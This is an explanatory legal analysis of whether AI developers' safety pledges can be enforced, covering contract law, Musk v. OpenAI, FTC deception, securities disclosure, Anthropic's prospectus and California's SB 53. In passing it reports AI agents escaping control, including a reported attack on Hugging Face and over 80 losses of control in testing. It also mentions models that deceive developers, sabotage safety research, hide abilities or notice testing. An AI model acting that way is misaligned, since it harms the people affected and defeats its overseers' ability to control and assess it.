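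### A promise to all the world

National courts can sometimes enforce a promise made to the public. In England the classic case is Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1892. The company sold the smoke ball, a device for inhaling carbolic acid fumes, and advertised a reward of £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using it three times a day for two weeks. The advertisement added that the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill bought a smoke ball, used it as directed for about two months and caught influenza. The company refused to pay.

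The judges found a contract. The advertisement was an offer to anyone who met its conditions, and Carlill accepted by using the ball, without having to notify the company first. Her consideration, meaning what she gave in return for the promise, was the inconvenience of using the ball at the company's request. The deposit showed that the company meant to be taken seriously, so it could not dismiss the reward as an advertiser's exaggeration.

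An AI developer that publishes the sentence "We will not deploy a model above the threshold" makes a clear promise to the public, but that promise does not fit the case of Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co well.

- *Offer.* The smoke ball company told readers what to do to earn the money. The developer has not asked anyone to do anything, so a court would probably see an announcement of policy.
- *Acceptance.* Carlill accepted by performing the conditions. The developer's sentence has none for a reader to perform. Approving of it, or continuing to use the developer's chatbot, is not enough.
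- *Consideration.* A customer pays for the service, but payment counts as consideration for the safety promise only if the promise is part of the same bargain. American courts in particular ask whether each side sought the other's promise or performance in exchange.
- *Intention.* A commercial promise often passes this test easily. But a company that describes its promise as voluntary and non-binding has given a court a strong reason to refuse enforcement. American law does not generally require a positive intention to be legally bound, though a clear statement that a promise should have no legal effect can prevent a contract.

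A developer could overcome most of these problems and give the public something firmer than a pledge. It might write the pledge into its customer contracts, or deposit a large sum that an independent body would pay out if the developer broke its word. In England, it could also execute a deed, a formal document that binds the signer without consideration, in favour of a defined group of people. In Pennsylvania, a statute makes a signed written promise enforceable without consideration if the signer states an intention to be legally bound. None of the joint AI texts uses a device of this kind.

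### Promises that someone relied on

Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable without consideration. Under section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, a court may enforce a promise if the speaker should reasonably have expected it to cause someone to act or hold back, it did so, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy, for example by compensating the person for what they lost instead of giving them what they were promised. English courts use the doctrine mainly as a defence against someone who goes back on a promise to give up existing rights, so a claimant in England could not normally base a new claim on it.

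Promissory estoppel is the legal doctrine closest to the moral account of reliance, and the retired employee in Feinberg v. Pfeiffer won her pension under it. But American courts have been much less willing to enforce promises about how a company will run its business.

In 1979 U.S. Steel announced the closure of its mills in Youngstown, Ohio. Managers had told the workers that the mills would stay open as long as they were profitable, and the workers had helped to raise productivity. A federal appeals court rejected the workers' claim in 1980, accepting the company's own method of calculating profit, under which the mills were unprofitable. A safety promise that applies only if the developer assesses a risk as too high could fail in the same way, because a court might accept the developer's own assessment that the risk was acceptable.

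The other case is even closer to the example of the invented developer that persuaded a city council to drop a law. Ypsilanti Township in Michigan gave General Motors tax reductions for its Willow Run plant after the company spoke at public hearings of keeping people employed there. When General Motors decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to stay. The state's court of appeals reversed the order in 1993. It treated the statements as the hopes and salesmanship expected of a company seeking a tax reduction, and held that the township could not reasonably have relied on them as a promise.

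The developer's sentence about the threshold is firmer than anything General Motors said, because it flatly states what the company will not do. A developer's lawyers would still stress every qualification in the surrounding policy, especially an amendment clause, because the more clearly a company reserves the right to change a promise, the harder it is to show that relying on it was reasonable.

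### Who could sue, and for what

A customer such as a hospital might choose the developer's model because of the promise. Its contract probably says that the written terms are the entire agreement, so it would be difficult to add a sentence from a policy page to the contract. Even if the hospital succeeded, its loss might be small. If the developer releases a different, dangerous model to other people, the hospital's own service still works. A large customer would do better to negotiate a clause that lets it end the contract and recover its fees if the developer crosses the threshold.

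An employee who gave up a better-paid job to join the developer has a more convincing case, particularly if a recruiter used the promise to persuade her. Courts in several states have enforced statements in staff handbooks and policies, but these cases usually concern the employee's own job or benefits. In Asmus v. Pacific Bell (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer may end a job-security policy of indefinite duration if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits already earned. A successful employee might recover lost pay but would be unlikely to get an order blocking a model's release.

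Investors can ask for promises in return for their money, so an early backer could have had a pledge not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities included in the investment terms. If the backer is relying only on a remembered conversation, a contract clause excluding earlier assurances may defeat the claim. Loss is also hard to prove, since releasing a more powerful model may make the shares more valuable. An investor who lost money because the company concealed a breach would more naturally sue over misleading statements.

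Most members of the public have given the developer nothing for its promise and changed nothing because of it, so their claims in contract and promissory estoppel both fail. The city council has a better claim because it gave up passing a law. But a judge may say that the council can still pass the law, so enforcing the promise is not the only way to avoid injustice.

Even a real contract between the government and the developer would not necessarily help the public. In Martinez v. Socoma Companies (1974), firms had agreed with the US government to train and employ residents of a poor district of Los Angeles, but allegedly failed to do so. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not sue, because the contracts did not show that the government meant to give them an enforceable right. An agreement on AI safety would have to say explicitly who may enforce it.

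A claimant in a US federal court also needs standing. They must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. A release that slightly raises everyone's risk of a catastrophe is unlikely to meet this test. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the claimants lacked standing to challenge a surveillance law because they only feared that the government would intercept their communications. State courts have their own rules, and some are more permissive, but a claimant there still needs a contract or a loss from reliance.

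The best remedy would be an injunction, a court order that stops the release, because damages come after the harm and a developer might be unable to pay for a disaster. To get the order, a claimant must persuade a judge that money would be inadequate and that the model is above the threshold. The developer usually has the test results, and it decides what they mean. So even with a binding contract, a claimant who cannot see those results before the release may be unable to make a case in time.

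### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested whether a developer's founding statements can bind it years later. Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He gave $38 million in seed funding through an intermediary, according to the International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI later created a for-profit business and took large investments from Microsoft. In 2023, Musk founded a competitor, xAI.

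Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, claiming breach of contract and promissory estoppel, among other things. He said that he, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" under which OpenAI would develop artificial general intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a nonprofit, and would share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise. He had no single signed document with those terms. His complaint relied mainly on two texts:

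- In an email of June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk answered, "Agree on all".
- In the certificate of incorporation of December 2015, OpenAI stated that its technology would benefit the public, that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and that it was not organised for anyone's private gain.

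OpenAI denied that there was any founding agreement, and the evidence for a contract had obvious weaknesses. The emails settled a plan between founders but left unclear what each would owe the other if the plan changed. The certificate is a public filing, not an agreement with a donor, and the phrases "seek to" and "when applicable" leave OpenAI considerable discretion over open source. But Musk did give money, so he could point to something he gave in return for the alleged promises, which most people who complain about a developer's promises cannot do. Musk withdrew the state case in June 2024, before the court had ruled on these points.

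He sued again in federal court that August. The main theory at trial was breach of charitable trust, which does not require a bargain. When someone gives property for a stated charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms, the recipient must use it for that purpose. In California, a charity's own declared purposes can bind it in the same way. The state's Supreme Court held in Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons (1964) that trustees could sue to stop a college founded to teach osteopathy from becoming a conventional medical school.

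Under charitable trust law, a public statement of purpose can bind an organisation for decades. But the obligation attaches to charitable assets, so this law is of little use against a developer that has always been a business. The gift's purpose, which the law protects, may also be broad. A duty to use money for humanity's benefit, for example, would not by itself settle whether OpenAI may release a particular model. Enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, so a donor such as Musk has to show that he also has standing to sue.

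Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports. The trial took place in Oakland, California, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a jury of nine. Its first phase covered the charitable trust claim and an unjust enrichment claim, in which Musk argued that OpenAI and the other defendants should not keep what they had gained at his expense.

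The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the court filings, explains that the first question on the verdict form for each claim was whether Musk had sued too late, and that jurors who answered yes were to skip the questions about what OpenAI had done. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, they unanimously answered yes for both claims. The verdict was only advisory, since a judge decides claims of this kind, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and adopted it in an order of 20 May.

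The time limit was three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Counted back from August 2024, these limits meant Musk could not rely on harm he suffered before August 2021 for the first claim or before August 2022 for the second. According to the International Business Times, the cut-off for another claim was November 2021. That date matches a three-year limit counted from November 2024, when Musk added Microsoft to the case. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI answered that someone so close to the company in its early years should have known much sooner.

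A developer's promise can be hard to enforce if the company weakens it gradually. Each step may seem too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the result is plainly different from the original promise, the period for suing over the decisive step may have ended.

Musk said immediately that he would appeal, but he ordinarily could not do so while other claims were pending, including the allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the first phase so that he could appeal. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case. When Mondaq reviewed the filings in August, she had not entered the separate judgment and he had not filed a notice of appeal. If Musk appeals the May verdict, the appeals court will first have to consider whether he sued in time. The question of what OpenAI promised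 in 2015 could go to trial again only if the court finds that he did.

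## Liability for misleading consumers and investors

Musk had to show that OpenAI owed him something, as claimants must in most claims about broken promises. Consumer and securities law don't require this, because they make a company liable for misleading people whether or not it was obliged to keep its promise to them. A regulator can therefore accuse a developer of deception without having a contract with it. The developer can't defend itself by saying that its promise was voluntary, because the law also covers false descriptions of voluntary practices. The remedy is narrower, though. A court can penalise the false statement and forbid the company to repeat it, but will seldom order the company to do what it promised.

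### The FTC's test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency in the United States. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets it act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The agency set out its test for deception in 1983 and applied it to AI in a proposed policy statement of July 2026, which Mondaq (2026) summarises. The FTC has to show three things:

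1. The company made a representation, left something out or engaged in some practice.
2. This was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect the consumer's decision about the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a developer writes on its subscription page, "We publish a safety report with every major model," then releases a new flagship model without a report and leaves the sentence up. The FTC would have a good case against the developer. The sentence is an express claim, and it is likely to mislead because a reasonable customer would take it to mean that a report exists for the model on sale. The developer could argue that it alone decides which models are "major", but the FTC looks at the overall impression on an ordinary reader, who would consider a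 flagship major. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material, and a customer might well want to read about a model's known failures before paying for it.

### The argument that the 2023 commitments were enforceable

Four days after the White House announced its eight commitments, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them. The FTC can act when a company breaks a promise it made to consumers in any medium, including a promise to follow voluntary principles. Senior people from the companies had affirmed the commitments in public, and some companies had repeated them on their websites. Much of the wording is vague, but the promises on testing and reporting are specific enough to enforce. State attorneys general have almost identical powers to the FTC's.

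The precedents mostly concern privacy. The FTC brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe. It also charged Google with deception over Google Buzz, a social network that Google launched in 2010 using information from people's Gmail accounts. Google's privacy policy had told users that it would ask for consent before using their information for a new purpose. In 2011 Google accepted an order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside privacy audits for 20 years, but it paid no fine.

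The next year the FTC accused Google of breaking that order by telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place tracking cookies on their devices by default, and then placing them. The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code, which is similar to an AI developer signing a voluntary commitment and ignoring it. Google paid $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for breaking an FTC order, but only about five hours of its 2011 revenue.

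Most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, according to the 2023 article, so judges have rarely ruled on the agency's theory. The safety commitments also differ from privacy promises in ways that could matter in court.

### Materiality, timing and revision

A promise to hold back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may affect which chatbot consumers choose, because they also choose products for reasons unrelated to how well they work. The FTC polices "Made in USA" labels, for example, even though where a shirt was sewn does not affect how it fits. A developer could argue that the promise does not affect anyone's choice because, unlike a privacy promise about the customer's own data, it protects everyone equally, including people who have never used the product. Evidence would help the agency answer this argument, such as a survey of subscribers or an advertisement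 in which the developer used its safety policy to attract customers.

Timing is a harder problem because a promise about the future is deceptive from the start only if the company doesn't intend to keep it or has no reasonable basis for making it. The privacy cases mostly avoid this problem because a privacy policy describes what a company is doing now. A company that breaks its policy while leaving it online is misdescribing its current conduct, as is a developer that claims to publish a safety report and doesn't. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before any pause was due. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that the promise was misleading when Anthropic made it or at some time before February 2026, and a sincere change of mind would not be enough.

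This gives developers a reason to revise a promise before they act against it. But revising it does not always protect them. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The FTC acted against the company in 2004. By the same reasoning, a developer that uses a safety promise to sell annual subscriptions should not drop the promise halfway through the year without offering refunds.

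A developer that revises a safety commitment also has to inform the people who relied on the original. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had published thresholds for its fourth safety level but not the detailed warning tests it had promised in 2023 to have ready by then. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The main version history did not explicitly mention that Anthropic had dropped the original commitment, though a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. The FTC says in its proposed AI statement that a disclaimer buried in terms of service is not enough, and that a disclosure must be more prominent the further it departs from what users expect. The proposal concerns model output, but disclosure in a marked-up PDF would probably fail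 the same standard. However, a consumer who never read the original policy has little basis for complaining about missing the revision.

### What an FTC order can achieve

Even if the FTC wins, a company may pay little at first, because the agency generally can't fine it for a first deceptive practice under Section 5. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court also ruled that the agency could not use its usual route to recover consumers' money in federal court. A company that later violates an FTC order can face a much larger penalty. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order.

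An order that only forbids further deception is weak protection against a dangerous model, because the developer can obey it by saying nothing more about safety. The audits in Google's order are a better precedent. If the FTC required a developer to run a safety programme and submit to outside assessments for 20 years, something like the 2026 Accord's audits would become a legal duty, though the FTC still would not decide which models the developer may release.

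### The investigation disclosed in September 2026

On 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The inquiry, which had begun that summer, concerns potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, on 14 October. The FTC is seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, along with some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It reportedly also wants testimony from top executives.

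The FTC's request for both marketing materials and incident records fits a deception case, since investigators can compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. But the FTC has not published its theory, and nothing public shows that it is relying on the 2023 commitments or the Accord. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. No step after the subpoenas has become public. In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, so a court may rule on some of these questions before the FTC decides whether to bring a case.

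Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, expects little from the Accord or the investigation. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she compared the Accord to the period when social media companies argued that old laws did not fit their technology and offered to police themselves. She advised taking reports of the investigation "with a huge grain of salt" because the current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said the president alone decides what the agency does. Ferguson is also vice chair of the task force that the Accord's signatories met in December. Yet Khan also identified a promising line of inquiry. She cited reporting that the companies knew their systems could behave in this way, even as their chief executives spoke of agents "going rogue". If a company reassured customers while its own tests showed the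 danger, the FTC would not need to prove that the company had broken a promise.

The December deadlines could also make the Accord more useful to the FTC. A company that advertises outside audits after 31 December without having hired an auditor would be making a false statement about its current practices.

### What investors have to prove

Investors have two main claims. Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, covers misleading statements wherever a company makes them, but the investor must prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers only the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The company is liable for a material misstatement in that document even if it acted honestly and carefully.

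A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A small chance of an accident that would ruin the company can therefore be material to its investors, even if consumers rarely consider it when they choose a chatbot.

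Two doctrines protect companies from liability for some statements about safety. The first covers puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, such as "we care deeply about safety". The second comes from a 1995 federal statute that protects listed companies from private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements. It applies if the company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false. It could cover "we plan to hire an auditor next year" but not "an auditor tested our latest model". The statute excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public, though a judge may still find that specific warnings kept a forecast from being misleading.

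### Mines, oil rigs and health insurance

In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had published favourable accident rates, which shareholders later alleged were false. A federal judge refused to dismiss their lawsuit in 2012, and Massey's new owner agreed to settle it for $265 million. In a criminal trial in 2015, a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, but acquitted him of charges that he had misled investors after the explosion by claiming that Massey did not condone violations and strove to comply with the rules.

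The shareholder litigation against BP shows why the scope of a safety policy matters. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. BP had told investors about its progress with a new safety management system, but shareholders alleged that it had not made clear that the system excluded contractor-owned rigs such as Deepwater Horizon. The judge dismissed claims over many of BP's general statements but let some claims over more specific ones proceed. A developer that advertises its safety framework without disclosing that it excludes models used only inside the company would run a similar risk. Incidents can arise from internal use, as with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

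Even so, the BP investors who bought shares before the explosion could not sue as a class. An appeals court held in 2015 that their method of calculating losses did not work for the whole group, since some might have bought even if they had known the true risk. BP later paid $175 million to settle with investors who bought after the explosion, while it was understating how much oil was leaking.

The health insurer Cigna described its policies for complying with Medicare rules and praised integrity in its code of ethics. Regulators then found serious failures and stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Investors sued, but in Singh v. Cigna (2019) the appeals court ruled entirely for the company, holding that no reasonable investor would have relied on such generic statements as a guarantee of compliance.

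Most of what AI executives say about responsibility is general, like Cigna's code of ethics. A model card is more like Massey's accident rates because it reports specific tests and results. A developer that made up an evaluation or concealed a failed one would face a serious risk of liability.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 made its safety language subject to these stricter rules. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its "commitment to" AI safety and responsibility. On its own, that phrase is probably puffery. Anthropic also explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance investors' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This describes a real legal duty,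 but a duty to balance interests gives directors considerable discretion.

The warnings are much more detailed. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, they fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages and include the possibility that models will develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company's warning that there is "no assurance that our efforts will be successful". In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic added that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the same draft called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying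 at the frontier. An investor who read that would have difficulty claiming to have expected long pauses.

The most specific disclosure came in an amendment on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic had not found that any current model crossed this threshold, but it was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had not always noticed such acceleration immediately. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering an update to the policy to preserve human control over frontier model development. Anthropic therefore told investors before they bought that it might soon meet the threshold and that the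 rules might change. The update's stated aim suggests stricter rules, but Anthropic did not promise them.

These warnings would not protect Anthropic if it already knew that a model had crossed the threshold, because a warning that something may happen can mislead when it has already happened. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court in California let investors sue over a warning about possible privacy failures because Google had allegedly already discovered one.

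Investors who simply dislike a change to the safety policy have no claim, and they can't vote it down. The founders control a single share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, investors who expected higher profits may one day be the ones with a grievance. Securities law protects them equally, so Anthropic must be as open about costly delays, including its current one, as about dangers.

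Section 11 poses little threat to Anthropic for now, because damages depend on how far the shares fall below the $83 offering price. They closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But investors generally have up to three years to sue, and Anthropic sold 956 million shares, so a collapse in the share price after a safety scandal could expose it to claims for tens of billions of dollars. Amodei's spoken pledge on the first day of trading to pace training and deployment was not part of the registration statement. An investor who sued over it under Rule 10b-5 would have to show that he did not mean it.

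### Free speech and the incentive to promise less

All of these rules create the most legal risk for developers that make specific claims, because regulators and investors can check published test results, thresholds and dates. A developer that merely calls itself responsible faces little risk. Lawyers will therefore advise developers to replace "will" with "aim to" in their commitments, or to publish nothing.

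When critics accused Nike of using sweatshops in the 1990s, it defended its factories in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's consumer laws, alleging that the defence was false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate and that the First Amendment protected its statements even if they were mistaken. The California Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in Kasky v. Nike (2002). It classed the statements as commercial speech because a business was making factual claims about its own operations to likely customers, and the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. Nike responded by withholding its next corporate responsibility report from the public. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and Nike settled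 for $1.5 million.

Under the California test, a developer that tells customers "we tested this model for help with biological weapons" is probably engaging in commercial speech. A chief executive's essay on whether governments should slow AI down is political speech, and its author should not have to fear a consumer lawsuit. Safety frameworks contain both kinds of statement, so courts would have to separate a developer's claims about its own tests from its opinions about how dangerous AI is. Private lawsuits like Kasky's are also harder to bring now. Since 2004, California has required private claimants under these laws to have lost money or property, and Kasky had not claimed any loss of his own.

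The risk that liability will lead developers to publish nothing is serious, and it is a reason to punish only statements that were misleading when the company made them or left them uncorrected. A developer that honestly reports a missed target should face little risk of liability. Saying nothing does not fully protect a developer either, because the FTC can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere don't outweigh. In 2015 an appeals court confirmed in FTC v. Wyndham that this power covers careless computer security, and the FTC could try to apply it to an AI company whose agents break into other people's systems. Legislators can also prevent developers from avoiding liability through silence by requiring them to publish their safety policies. California has done this and has also banned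 false statements about those policies.

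## Laws that give published safety policies legal force

A legislature can make safety policies binding without writing any safety standards itself, by requiring each developer to publish a policy and penalising any that does not follow its own. The developer still writes its own policy, but it owes compliance to the state, so enforcement does not require proof of a bargain, a loss from reliance or a misled customer. California did this in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026.

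### California's SB 53

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

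A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, the statute's term for a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of models used only internally. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

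SB 53 requires developers to "comply with" their own published safety policies, which makes what they write there a legal duty. But the legislature set no thresholds, and a developer can satisfy much of the law's list of required content by describing whatever approach it takes. For example, it must explain how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had included outside audits in an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He left them out of SB 53 but expects them to return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

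A developer may also change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the statute sets no standard for the justification.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework because it honestly misread it has still failed to comply, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

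Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, which apply only to large developers and have a maximum of $1 million per violation. Because the evidence will usually be inside the company, SB 53 protects employees who work on risk assessment if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own practices while enabling the government to check their claims. The paper adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

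### Crossing a threshold and rewriting it

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion writes in its framework that it will not release a model that could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon unless tests show that the model's safeguards work. Its newest model could give that help and the safeguards fail the tests, but the developer releases it anyway.

In California, the developer's failure to comply with its own framework is one violation. By the day of release, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. Leaving out the failed tests would be a second violation. Announcing that it had followed its framework would be a third, because nobody who had seen the results could reasonably believe that. The maximum penalty for all three is $3 million, or 0.15% of the developer's annual revenue. The total could be higher if a court counted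 each day of release as a new violation, which the statute leaves open.

SB 53 provides for penalties but not orders to withdraw a model. The attorney general could try to get such an order under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that break other laws.

Now suppose a week before the release, the developer publishes a new framework whose threshold covers only models that could make a biological weapon without human help, and explains that its rivals have already released models like its own. The new model falls below the threshold, so the developer complies with its current framework, and it has published its justification on time. It must still report its risk assessments, which may alert the public to the danger, but SB 53 does not prevent the release. The attorney general would have a case only if the developer misled people, for instance by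 attributing the change to new research when the real reason was a rival's launch. The same rules left Anthropic free in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, since it published the new policy and its reasons.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the classification as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level.

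The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework called for special safeguards at the High level against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

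OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on tests and the judgement of its internal experts. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the framework ambiguous.

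The timing of the clarification weakens OpenAI's defence. If long-range autonomy was already a condition in the framework, OpenAI complied as long as its assessment of the model was sound. If the safety report added the condition, OpenAI had changed its policy and should have published a modified framework with a justification. The good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, but it would not excuse a release without required safeguards. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but none has decided whether to read a safety framework the same way.

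The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has not publicly brought a case over this release. It did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the July attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither that article nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues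 OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Wiener called that a mistake. Under the statute, for example, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The older laws also give the state remedies that SB 53 lacks. The state is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

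### A separate policy for regulators

In May 2026, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework for SB 53. The Preparedness Framework continues as the company's own approach, including where its practices go beyond the law. SB 53's duty to comply therefore applies to the new document.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. Unlike the new framework, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model further if it reaches a "critical" level of capability. It also commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, whereas under the new framework OpenAI "may" seek their input. The new framework applies mainly to released models and covers internal ones only in some cases.

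The framework contains one firm rule, that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the framework does not assign particular safeguards to each level of risk. It also describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory. A group repeating the Midas Project's complaint under this text would have much less to cite.

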